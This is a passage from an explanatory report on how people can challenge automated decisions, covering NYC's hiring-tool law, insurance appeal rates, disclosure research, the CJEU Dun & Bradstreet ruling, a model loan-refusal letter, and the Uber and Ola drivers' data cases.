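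In its reply, the department said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied on complaints because it lacked resources. It fully accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations, including clearer instructions and better training for staff who handle complaints. It declined to research why so few people had complained, or to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint. But if hardly anyone can detect a breach, and most of those who call end up at the wrong office, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers are obeying the law.

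### Ignorance, missing notices or a broken complaint route?

There may have been only two complaints because applicants didn't know about the law, never learned that an employer had used a tool, or made complaints that got lost. All three probably contributed, and rough arithmetic helps compare them.

The lost calls can't explain much. If a quarter of callers got through, two recorded complaints imply about eight attempts. With only twelve test calls, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%, which would mean between four and 36 attempts. (This treats every complaint as a phone call and ignores chance variation in the number of complaints.) Even 36 attempts in two years would be very few in a city of more than eight million people. But the poor instructions may have stopped others from trying at all, which test calls can't measure.

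New Yorkers do complain to this department about other things. In 2024 it received 436 complaints about paid sick leave, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Paid Safe and Sick Leave complaint statistics for 2024* (2025), a summary of a city hearing. It received another 206 under the Fair Workweek law on work schedules, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Fair Workweek complaint statistics for recent years* (2025). Those workers could easily see that something was wrong, as when an employee checks her pay and finds she wasn't paid for a day she was ill.

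A closer comparison is the city's pay transparency law, which also protects job applicants and requires employers to state a pay range in job adverts. A different city agency handles these cases, and by December 2024 it had received 858 inquiries and 61 claims, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Number of complaints received regarding noncompliance with wage transparency laws* (2024). This suggests that job applicants do sometimes complain about employers they don't yet work for. However, they can see from an advert that the pay range is missing, but not that a computer will rank the replies.

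Hiring tools are hard to challenge partly because the applicants with the best grounds for complaining about a missing notice are the least likely to know it. If an applicant finds no notice, the employer may have used a tool without giving the required notice, or may not have used one at all, and she can't tell which. A proper notice would tell her that the employer used a tool, but would also leave her with one less thing to complain about.

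The department did little outreach and didn't study how many applicants had heard of the law, so the number is unknown. But the Cornell students' work was an unplanned test of how much knowing about the law could help. They had an hour of training on what to look for, far more than a public campaign could give anyone, and half an hour for each employer. They still couldn't establish that any employer without a notice had broken the law. Teaching every New Yorker as much about the law as those students knew would have made more applicants suspicious, and perhaps led more of them to complain, but hardly any could have supported their complaints with evidence.

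The best explanation for the small number of complaints is therefore that applicants rarely learned that an employer had used a tool covered by the law. Ignorance of the law was probably the second most important cause, followed by the broken complaint route, which lost some of the complaints people did make. This ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured the three causes separately. A survey could do so fairly easily by asking recent applicants whether an employer had told them about a hiring tool, whether they knew of the law and whether they had tried to complain.

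Whether people complain may also depend on what a complaint could achieve. An applicant who wins her case under Local Law 144 may get the employer fined, but she doesn't get the job or a second review of her application. An employee who complains about sick leave, by contrast, may get the money she is owed. Some applicants who suspected a breach may have reasonably chosen to apply for other jobs instead of complaining.

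Accounts differ on whether the city can look for breaches without waiting for applicants to complain. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to start its own investigations. Timko and Schmidt, however, report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, notes that the department's head can issue subpoenas. It also describes a marked change since Sam Levine took over at the start of 2026. Levine used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, a national regulator. His department now has more money and staff and a new division for research and data analysis, and algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities.

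Hoodline reports that in May 2026 city council member Julie Won proposed a separate AI office inside the department. The office would run an online complaint portal, carry out public outreach and recommend enforcement. The portal would help people who already want to complain, and the outreach would help people who don't know the law. Neither would reveal a hiring tool that an employer doesn't disclose, so the department would still have to question employers who publish nothing.

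### When the refusal itself mentions an appeal

Nadia is in a better position than a job applicant in New York because her bank has to mention her right to a human assessment when it refuses her. American health insurers also have to tell patients how to appeal when they refuse to cover a treatment, so their appeal rates give some idea of how many people respond to this kind of notice.

KFF, an American health policy research organisation, compiles figures that insurers report to the federal government on Medicare Advantage, a scheme of private plans mostly for people over 65. In 2023, these insurers refused about 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed their decision in 81.7% of those appeals.

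People with private plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed much less often, challenging fewer than 1% of refused claims in the same year. Insurers upheld 56% of the refusals that people challenged.

Both groups receive a notice with the refusal, so the notice can't explain why one appealed more than ten times as often as the other. The type of refusal probably matters more. A patient who needs approval in advance is still waiting for the treatment, and her doctor wants it to go ahead. A refused claim often concerns treatment that has already happened. It may involve a small sum, a duplicate bill, or a missing code that the hospital can correct by resubmitting the claim.

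These figures don't separate automated refusals from the rest, so we can't tell from them whether people challenge software more or less readily than they challenge humans. They still give a rough range. Out of 1,000 refused borrowers, fewer than ten would ask for a review if they behaved like the marketplace patients, and about 117 would if they behaved like the Medicare Advantage patients. Nadia has no doctor to write to the bank for her, which is one reason to expect the lower end.

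Social media users in the EU have close to the full set of rights that Nadia would want. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a user's post must give her reasons, tell her whether it used automated means and explain how she can challenge the removal. She can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months, and the platform may not leave the decision on her complaint entirely to software. She can also reread her own post and judge whether it broke the rules, whereas Nadia has never seen the bank's file.

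### What a use rate leaves out

A low appeal rate and a high reversal rate don't show that most people who don't appeal would have won. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 82% of the refusals that people challenged, and people left about 2.8 million unchallenged. Applying the same rate to those would mean that insurers wrongly refused some 2.3 million more treatments. That could be true, but the 82% rate covers only the refusals that people challenged.

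In an invented example, two banks each refuse 10,000 loans in a year. At each bank, 100 people ask for a review, and the reviewers correctly reverse 80 of those refusals.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Requests for review | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals reversed | 80 | 80 |
| All wrong refusals, challenged or not | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong refusals that nobody challenged | 20 | 1,920 |

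Both banks have a use rate of 1% and a reversal rate of 80%, so a regulator who sees only the first three rows can't tell the banks apart. At Bank A, 80% of the people with a wrong refusal got it corrected, and almost everyone who didn't ask for a review had nothing to gain from one. At Bank B, only 4% did, a serious problem that the low use rate hides.

Platforms are a real example of Bank A's situation. They remove huge amounts of spam, and most spammers have no honest case to make and can just open another account. A very low appeal rate would therefore be no cause for concern if the removed posts were spam, but it would be if they were posts by journalists. This makes a single rate for all removals of little use for judging whether the appeal system works.

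For Medicare Advantage, the published figures show only that between 9.6% and about 98% of refusals would be reversed if all were appealed. Insurers reversed about 306,000 of the 3.2 million refusals, or 9.6%. The lower limit assumes that none of the unchallenged refusals would have been reversed on appeal, and the upper limit assumes that all of them would have been. More precise reversal rates for appealed cases would not narrow the range much.

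Estimating more closely how many unchallenged refusals were wrong requires knowing how people who appeal differ from people who don't. Some differences would make unchallenged refusals more likely to be correct than challenged ones. Doctors have limited time and will mostly appeal when they expect to win, and a borrower is more likely to write to the bank if she has spotted a mistake. Other differences would have the opposite effect. The Pennsylvanians who ignored letters about food assistance looked needier than those who phoned, and a patient who needs the treatment her insurer refused may be too ill to appeal.

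A reversal doesn't always prove that the original decision was a mistake. A doctor may send in a test result that the insurer had not seen, in which case both the refusal and the reversal were reasonable given the information available. A bank might lend to a persistent customer just to end the argument. And a bank that upholds every refusal may have made no mistakes, or may have a reviewer who never overrules the computer. A reviewer who confirms Nadia's score after checking the same file, with the same income missing, would serve her badly.

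Researchers could find out more by making it easier for some people to appeal. A bank could send its usual refusal email to 10,000 people chosen at random, and the same email with a one-click review button to another 10,000. Suppose that 100 people in the first group ask for a review and 80 succeed, while in the second group 300 ask and 180 succeed. The button has then led to 200 more requests and 100 more successes, so about half of the extra requests were justified. That is lower than the 80% success rate in the first group, but it would show that many people with a good case don't ask for a review when they get the usual email.

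In the Pennsylvania food assistance trial, people who had needed a prompt were about as likely to qualify as people who hadn't. We can't assume the same for people refused loans, most of whom don't know whether the bank made a mistake.

A regulator could also draw a few hundred refusals at random from a bank's records, instead of relying on appeals, and have an independent person check each one. This would give an error rate for everyone the bank refused, including people who never thought of complaining. The checker would have to ask applicants for their payslips, because a mistake may not be visible in the bank's file. Everything in Nadia's file is consistent with the refusal, and someone can only find the mistake by comparing the file with her two salaries.

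## What must a notice or explanation contain for people to act on it?

The refusal email is the obvious place for the bank to show Nadia the income figure it used, but this helps only if people read and use the information that companies must give them by law. Two American law professors have argued for years that people mostly don't.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Discourse* (2011) that disclosure laws fail to inform people or improve their decisions, and often harm those they should protect. They wrote in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), an essay on their later book, that disclosure "does not work; it cannot be fixed".

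Legislators make lenders explain loans because borrowers know less about loans than lenders do. But people who know little about loans will also struggle to understand a complicated explanation, and probably won't enjoy reading it. Governments have spent decades trying to simplify these explanations with summaries, charts, boxes and scores, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider see little progress.

Even an excellent form must compete with others for people's attention. The CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, used experiments to design better mortgage forms, which did well in the laboratory. But the CFPB's form is only one of at least 50 that borrowers receive when they sign a real mortgage, and together these can easily exceed a hundred pages. Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare people's attention to a common pasture that every legislator uses and nobody looks after. They would drop the legal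 duties to provide such forms without necessarily replacing them, arguing that people lose nothing when a useless form disappears.

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. So few readers are probably not enough to keep sellers honest, though some legal scholars had hoped a careful minority would be.

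If loan applicants behaved the same way, a notice in the bank's privacy policy would reach ten or twenty of every 10,000. (Far more people than that told Eurobarometer in 2019 that they read privacy statements in full, so either they read those more often than software licences, or they exaggerate.)

The software study is good evidence against relying on the notices the GDPR requires companies to give people when collecting their data. It is weaker evidence about refusal emails, because the software shoppers were about to get what they wanted and the licence was a delay. Nadia will almost certainly open her email, since it is about her and she has just been refused something she wanted, though she may stop after the first sentence.

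Text that people skip at first can still harm them later. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of how people respond to contracts that a seller obtained by fraud. Clauses that people had not read when they signed had a significant psychological effect on them once they discovered the deception. Nadia might similarly search the bank's terms after the refusal, find a sentence saying that applicants accept automated scoring, and conclude that she has agreed to the result.

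### Information at the moment of a choice

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), the best-known defence of disclosure, Fung, Graham and Weil argue that new information works when it becomes part of a decision people are already making, so it has to reach them when they choose, in a form they can use. In *Targeting Transparency* (2013), they describe the full sequence. People have to see the information, understand it and let it affect their choice. The company then has to notice the changed choices and improve something in response. Restaurant hygiene grades and five-star car safety ratings use easy formats, and some rating systems of this kind have been highly effective.

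Weil and colleagues concede that many disclosure policies fail these tests. They prefer a ban where informed choices would still leave people in danger, as with mercury in food. They also attribute failure to bad execution. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, a chapter on the same theme, mentions American reports on drinking water that give people no measures they can compare.

Both sides agree that long, general documents tend to fail, but they disagree about whether legislators can write enough good disclosures to justify the effort. In The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), a debate about the book, Eric Orts cited fuel economy standards and the Energy Star label for appliances as successes the book omits. Lauren Willis thought the deeper problem was that firms can use disclosure to bind consumers to terms they would never expect.

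A refusal email arrives at a useful time, because Nadia has to decide that week whether to accept the decision. But a diner who sees a bad hygiene grade only has to walk to the next restaurant, whereas Nadia has to write to someone and find a payslip, and an email that only informs her leaves her with most of that work still to do.

*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* suggests a compromise that saves people's attention for surprises. Sellers could enforce unexpected and unfavourable terms only if they put them in a standard warning box, with the most important first. For a refused borrower, the surprises are that the bank has one salary on file and that a person can review the decision. The notice should state both before it mentions the bank's commitment to responsible lending.

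Making information prominent also has risks. A researcher who had tested three disclosure formats said in an interview on a law firm's website (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) that new designs might "work too well". They could reduce mistakes but still increase inequality, because some vulnerable consumers made choices that suited them in the short term and might hurt them later. A refusal email with "You qualify for €4,000 today" in large type could lead someone who is short of money to make such a choice.

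### A phone contract for €10 a month

EU law now sets out much of what an explanation must contain, following the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, referred to as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

Dun & Bradstreet disclosed a score to CK and said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. The data protection authority ordered the firm to explain its logic, but the firm went to court, arguing that anything more was a trade secret. It lost in October 2019. It still told CK nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already told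 her enough, so she sued again.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this, the firm would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the firm used and, according to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. A firm also can't excuse itself by saying that its system is complicated.

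The judges based this on the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their view and contest the decision. To do that, people must first be able to understand the explanation. The judges said the Austrian court could, for example, accept an explanation of how far different data about CK would have changed the result. Since the firm's own account didn't fit the refusal, the firm also had to explain the difference.

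A firm that claims information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied people access where it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

The Court said that the right to an explanation of the logic is separate from the right to check one's data, which comes from the opening words of Article 15. The bank could therefore explain its logic well without mentioning the €1,450 monthly income in Nadia's file, so she should ask for both the explanation and her data. The ruling concerns purely automated decisions, so it doesn't settle what a deployer would owe under Article 86 of the AI Act when a human took part. It also came more than five years after CK first won in court.

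### Why an explanation may not show a mistake

Suppose the bank follows the Court's example and tells Nadia that she would have got the loan with €350 more a month. This is true, but she will probably conclude that she needs a better-paid job, even though she already earns another €520 from her second job.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish two ways of responding to a refusal. In what computer scientists call recourse, the person accepts that the decision was right and wants to know what to change to get a different decision. In contestation, she thinks the decision was wrong and needs evidence to overturn it. Researchers have built many tools for recourse and very few for contestation.

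A refusal can be wrong in two ways. Say a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%. It might refuse a borrower with an 85% chance who would have repaid. In that case it followed its own rule, accepting that it would sometimes lose such customers. It might also break the rule by refusing a borrower whose correct data put her chance at 95%. Freiesleben and colleagues think a bank should reverse either decision if the borrower can show that it was wrong, although nobody can know when the bank decides whether she would have repaid.

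Standard explanation methods rarely provide that proof. One popular method, LIME, estimates how each factor affects the score in cases close to the applicant's. It might show that asking for a *larger* loan raises her chance of approval, which looks absurd. The paper proves that, even if she is right that this is absurd, it shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere near her case. Roughly the same is true of counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar applicant who got the opposite result. Nearly all models make mistakes somewhere, so the bank can agree with her and still refuse the loan.

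Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that are strong enough:

- The bank used wrong data, and the right data would have changed the result. This is Nadia's case.
- The model ignored something important, such as a signed contract for a better job starting in January.
- Equally good models disagree about her.

A bank that trains a scoring model makes some arbitrary choices, and different choices would have produced other models that predict repayment just as well overall. Suppose there are 100 such models, of which 70 refuse an applicant and 30 approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. If the bank picked its model at random from these 100, it had at least a 30% chance of misjudging her.

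This doesn't mean there is a 30% chance that *her refusal* was a mistake. If she really is too risky, all 70 refusing models are right, including the bank's. So disagreement between models is a good reason for a person to look at the file, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision than a missing salary.

The paper recommends that banks show people their data, accept extra evidence, report how much equally good models disagree, and let people try a limited number of different inputs. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also suggests allowing a limited number of tries, and argues that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. Nadia could enter €1,970 instead of €1,450 and see the refusal become an approval, which the bank would find hard to dispute.

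Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to this evidence, but their argument relies on a broad reading of the right to an explanation that courts are not bound to accept. They admit that their proposals could be expensive and expose company secrets. They also assume that the bank wants to lend to everyone who will repay. If the bank would rather save the cost of reviewing small loans, the borrower's proof may not help her, and they leave that problem unresolved.

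### What legal experts made of the explanations

Lawyers who specialise in the GDPR should be better than most people at using an explanation to challenge a decision. For *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked legal experts to act as legal adviser to a fictional bank that refuses loans using a model trained on German credit data. The experts judged several explanations of the kind that computer scientists produce. The researchers contacted about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews.

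The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete and of little use for exercising rights. A chart of which factors matter to the model overall did worst, since it contained nothing about the customer. Tables showing slightly different customers whom the model would have accepted did better. A small majority thought people could use these tables to contest a decision, though not to check whether it was lawful and fair. Several experts asked for plain text instead of charts.

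The tables also listed the customer's own data, which one expert saw as an advantage because "the consumer is empowered to verify that their data are entered correctly". Another noted that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". These remarks suggest that a refused borrower needs to see her data and have a way to object more than she needs an explanation of the model.

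The experts considered one customer whom the bank had rightly refused as a high risk and one whom it had refused by mistake. They gave almost the same answers for both. They may have thought that everyone deserves the same information, as one of them said, but the result also fits the argument that the explanation of a wrong refusal can look like the explanation of a right one. Nine experts are far too few for percentages, and they were imagining what customers would understand.

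### Do explanations help people spot errors or appeal?

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for about fifty years. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), they must state the "principal reasons", list only factors they actually scored, and not leave out a main one. The notices should discourage discrimination and help people correct errors or improve their next application. But *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found that the usual methods for picking the reasons can highlight things a borrower can't change, or things that wouldn't help her if she changed them.

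Experiments that put people in the position of a loan applicant mostly measure opinions. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), participants rated explanations that gave explicit steps as easier to act on than counterfactuals. This supports telling Nadia exactly what to do, but it doesn't show that she would do it. Clear instructions could even mislead her if the steps are wrong. For example, if she were told to "increase your monthly income by €350", she would look for a third job.

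In *Information That Matters* (2024), people asked questions about an algorithmic decision system and rated their understanding of it before and after getting answers. They generally rated their understanding as high, but differed a lot in how much detail they could give. Feeling better informed didn't necessarily make them more confident in their own decisions.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites older psychological research by Langer, who found that people notice when an explanation is missing but may accept an empty one, at least when little is at stake. A bank that refuses a loan because "your score did not meet our criteria" has given a nearly empty explanation, since the applicant learns only that they failed the bank's test. Customers might still say they were satisfied with it, so a satisfaction survey might miss the problem.

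Studies of people who get advice from an AI system test error-spotting more directly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked users' eyes as they considered an AI system's suggestions. When explanations were on the screen, users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, and accepted as many suggestions as they did without explanations.

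These participants are more like the bank's reviewer than like Nadia, who knows what she earns and has a reason to doubt the refusal. A reviewer who reads a fluent explanation of the low score may feel reassured and never ask for a payslip, so it might help for reviewers to look at the borrower's documents before reading the explanation.

Some evidence suggests that people may not appeal if they don't know how. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West of social media users whose posts a platform had removed. The 230 who appealed reported difficulties, such as being told they could appeal but not how. Another 245 didn't appeal, and some said they hadn't known how or hadn't expected an answer. These are people's own accounts, so we can't tell how many more would have appealed with better instructions.

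### Two versions of Nadia's letter

The bank's lawyers might be happy with this:

> Dear Madam,
>
> We regret that we cannot accept your application for a personal loan of €6,000. We assessed your creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, including data on your income, expenditure, employment and payment history. Your score did not meet our lending criteria.
>
> In accordance with the applicable legislation, you may request human intervention, express your point of view and contest the decision under the procedure in section 14.3 of our General Terms and Conditions. For meaningful information about the logic involved, please consult our Privacy Policy.

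The notice mentions the automated processing, the human assessment and the procedure, as the consumer credit directive requires, though a court might not accept a reference to section 14.3 as enough. Nadia could read the whole notice without learning that the bank has her income wrong.

A usable version, with invented names and numbers, could look like this:

> Dear Nadia,
>
> We have turned down your application for a €6,000 loan. A computer program made this decision. Until 15 January 2027, you can ask a person at the bank to look at it again, free of charge.
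>
> **Please check the figures we used**
> Income: €1,450 a month, from one employer. Rent: €610 a month. Other loans: none. Missed payments: none.
>
> **Why we refused**
> Your income was too low for a loan of this size. With €1,800 a month and the same rent, the program would have approved it.
>
> **What you can do**
> If a figure is wrong, or we have left out income such as a second job, send us a payslip that shows it. You can also tell us about anything else we should consider. You don't have to prove a mistake to get a review.
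>
> **How to reach us**
> Press "Ask for a review" below, answer this email or phone Claire Morel on 04 00 00 00 00. She can change the decision, and she will reply within 14 days.
>
> **Free help**
> The Lyon consumer advice centre is independent of the bank and can help you write to us. Its number is 04 00 00 00 01.

The evidence for these changes is uneven:

| Change | Evidence for it | Weak point |
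|---|---|---|
| Shows the data | Freiesleben and colleagues argue that wrong data can justify a reversal; an expert in the study by State and colleagues saw that customers could check them | Neither tested whether refused borrowers notice a wrong figure |
| Gives the main reason and the income that would have been enough | The CJEU suggested this kind of explanation | Poor at revealing errors unless the data stand next to it |
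| Says what to correct and which document to send | Participants in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* preferred explicit steps | They rated explanations and didn't have to act |
| Names a contact and offers a button | Users in the survey that *Designing for Contestation* describes lacked instructions; simpler tax-credit notices got more people to claim | Claiming a benefit is easier than disputing a decision |
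| Gives deadlines for the borrower and the bank | None from an experiment; some of the social media users expected no answer | A distant deadline might encourage people to put it off |
| Names a source of free help | In Pennsylvania, a letter offering help with food assistance worked better than a letter alone | The charity there had staff ready to do the paperwork |

The second letter is more than twice as long as the first, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider would probably consider a fault. Because of its length, it puts the refusal, the review and the deadline first, and the figures next. It leaves out her right to complain to the data protection authority, which the bank could mention in its reply if the reviewer confirms the refusal. It also doesn't offer a smaller loan.

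A bank may worry that revealing the €1,800 figure will tempt people to invent income. It asks for a payslip partly to prevent this, although someone could forge one. The bank would need to be more careful about revealing factors that are harder to verify.

Researchers could test the two letters without real borrowers by giving each participant one of the letters and a fictional borrower's details, including payslips and a rent contract. Half of the participants would have a mistake in their file. A good letter would lead many of those participants, but few of the others, to ask for a correction. If a letter led everyone to ask for a review, that would not show that it helped people spot mistakes.

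The number of review requests would be a poor measure of success for real letters too. Most refused borrowers may find that every figure is right, and some who would have asked for a review out of suspicion will then not ask for one. A bank that sends the better letter could get fewer requests than before and still correct more of its mistakes.

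## Can organisations use these rights on people's behalf?

The more usable version of Nadia's refusal letter ends with the phone number of a consumer advice centre. If she calls, an adviser could tell her she is entitled to have a person look at the refusal, then leave her to request it herself. The adviser could also write to the bank for her, enclose her payslips and argue her case if the bank says no. If the centre had heard from forty other people refused by the same bank, it could complain to the data protection authority about how the bank handles all its applications.

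In each case the centre is an intermediary, meaning that it helps someone use a right or uses it for them. But Nadia may get less for herself when she has less to do. If the adviser only explains her right, she still has to write the letter, but she gets the loan if the bank accepts it. A complaint about the bank's whole system may need almost nothing from her. But it may also take six years and end with a fine that goes to the state, while the bank's refusal of her loan stands.

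### Helpers who aren't lawyers

People with legal problems often talk first to someone at a food bank or a hostel. Mulqueen and Wintersteiger call these first contacts trusted intermediaries in *Understanding Local Legal Needs*, a study of the English city of Coventry published in March 2025. They interviewed staff at seven community organisations, including a food bank, a women's training centre and a charity for homeless young people. They also interviewed 35 people who had struggled with legal problems and had received support from these organisations.

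Most of the 35 people knew little about their rights, and they commonly had four to six connected problems, such as a stopped benefit that led to rent arrears. Staff noticed when somebody had a right they didn't know about. They referred people to advisers, filled in forms with them and sometimes argued with an office on their behalf. People who had this support did much better than those who handled their problems alone or did nothing, and found it easier to get legal advice.

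The study can't show how much of the difference was due to the helpers, because it had no control group and people who accept help with one problem may be better at dealing with other problems anyway. But the finding fits the Pennsylvania food-assistance trial, in which help with the application got more people enrolled than a letter alone.

*Delivering Justice to the Poor* (2013), by the economists Justin Sandefur and Bilal Siddiqi, provides a stronger test. It reports a randomised trial in rural Liberia of community paralegals who offered free mediation and advocacy. (Justin Sandefur is not the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur.) The paralegals' clients got better results in their disputes, and their households had more secure access to food.

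The trial shows that a helper without a law degree can improve people's lives as well as their knowledge. But Liberian villagers had very poor access to the formal courts, so even modest help could make a large difference. Many village disputes also suit a mediator, who can get two neighbours to talk. An adviser in Lyon can't settle Nadia's dispute over a score that way, and depends on the bank to open the file.

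Nobody has run such a trial for AI decisions. The Coventry organisations would have some trouble helping with them, since Mulqueen and Wintersteiger found that their support was often ad hoc and limited by what staff knew about the law. It worked better when they could quickly ask a specialist. A food bank volunteer who knows about human review could suggest it to a visitor refused a loan, and could mention it to hundreds of people a year, so teaching helpers may be a cheaper way to spread the knowledge than teaching everybody.

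### How the Uber and Ola drivers got their data

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola are the best-known people to have used rights over automated decisions through an organisation. The companies' software assigns passengers to drivers, sets fares and looks for signs of fraud. Uber messaged some drivers that it had closed their accounts for fraud, and they lost that income without anyone at Uber speaking to them.

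The drivers had help from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union that the UK drivers belonged to, and from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit founded by James Farrar. Farrar also won a UK Supreme Court ruling that Uber drivers have workers' rights. Drivers register with Worker Info Exchange for help requesting their data, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. They receive the data themselves, then decide whether to add it to a "data trust", a shared pool that lets the group compare many drivers' records.

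The drivers first made access requests under Article 15 of the GDPR, asking for their personal data and an explanation of how the software matched them with passengers, calculated fares and rated them. They also asked Ola for their "fraud probability score" and earnings profile. Uber gave them only a general description of the data in a PDF, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a set of case summaries. The drivers then sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters.

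In 2021 the district court ruled partly in the claimants' favour. It rejected Uber's argument that drivers who organised to request their data were abusing their rights, and accepted that unions and other groups may set up a data trust, according to TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*, which gives the claimants' account. The union and Worker Info Exchange objected to other parts of the judgments and appealed.

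In a separate case that April, the court ordered Uber to reinstate dismissed drivers, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. This was a default judgment, made without a defence from Uber, so it is weak evidence of how a contested case would have ended.

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the appeals concerned three groups of drivers: six who wanted data from Uber, three who wanted data from Ola, and four whose accounts Uber had closed. All worked in the UK except one of the four, who was based in Portugal. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled mostly in the drivers' favour.

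The judges first had to decide whether these were automated decisions. They read the right to an explanation as covering only decisions that seriously affect the person and are made without meaningful human involvement. But they found that assigning rides, setting fares, rating drivers, scoring them for fraud and closing accounts could all qualify. Uber said that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each suspected fraud by hand, but according to WageIndicator, the court found no evidence that this was much more than symbolic. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that, for three of the four drivers, Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

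The companies also had to say which factors the software used and, in general terms, how much each one counted. They could keep only some details secret to protect their business. Uber had a month to hand over the data in a usable electronic format, which ruled out PDF.

In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on the rulings, legal scholar Metikoš (2023) calls them a partial victory. He would have preferred a wider right that also covers decisions a human makes with crucial help from an algorithm.

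Uber didn't fully comply. In October 2023, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in a case about two dismissed drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The drivers obtained data, a partial explanation and, for some of them, penalty payments. The appeals were about information, so winning them didn't by itself reopen an account or replace lost earnings.

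One driver probably could not have achieved this alone. He would have had to know about Article 15, work out what to ask a company whose systems he had never seen, find a Dutch lawyer and keep going for about three years. The organisations supplied nearly all of that. But the drivers had to notice that something was wrong, contact the union, send requests in their own names and become parties to a lawsuit against the company they worked for.

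### What 171 French drivers started

French Uber drivers used a different method, which didn't require them to sue. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

The complaint led to three fines:

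- In December 2023 the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million for failings in how it informed drivers, as CNIL's *UBER* (2024) reports. One finding was that the form for requesting data took too many steps to reach in the app.
- In July 2024 it fined Uber €290 million for sending personal data outside the EU without enough protection, according to CNIL's *Data transfers outside the EU* (2024).
- In 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for closing drivers' accounts automatically between 2018 and 2022 and not telling drivers enough about it. Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

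If all three fines stand, a complaint on behalf of 171 people will have led to fines of about €1.1 billion. Uber calls the latest fine disproportionate and told Just Auto that it concerns "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". That objection partly supports the drivers' side, because Uber did change its practices, which also benefits drivers who had never heard of the LDH. But the fines go to the state, so a driver who lost three months' income in 2019 has to claim compensation separately.

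The newest case seeks compensation for all the drivers it covers. Worker Info Exchange's international arm filed the claim in Amsterdam in September 2026, relating to about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports that it covers seven countries, including France, Poland and the UK. The organisation alleges that Uber's software unlawfully uses data about each driver to set pay and allocate work. Uber denies this, and says that whether a driver has accepted or rejected trips in the past doesn't affect what it offers them.

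Even in this case, WIE International needs the support of as many drivers as possible, so its agreement with them includes a request for a mandate from each one. Under the Dutch rules on collective claims, people who live in the Netherlands are normally included unless they opt out, but people elsewhere normally have to opt in. A driver in Warsaw may therefore get nothing unless he hears of the claim and signs up.

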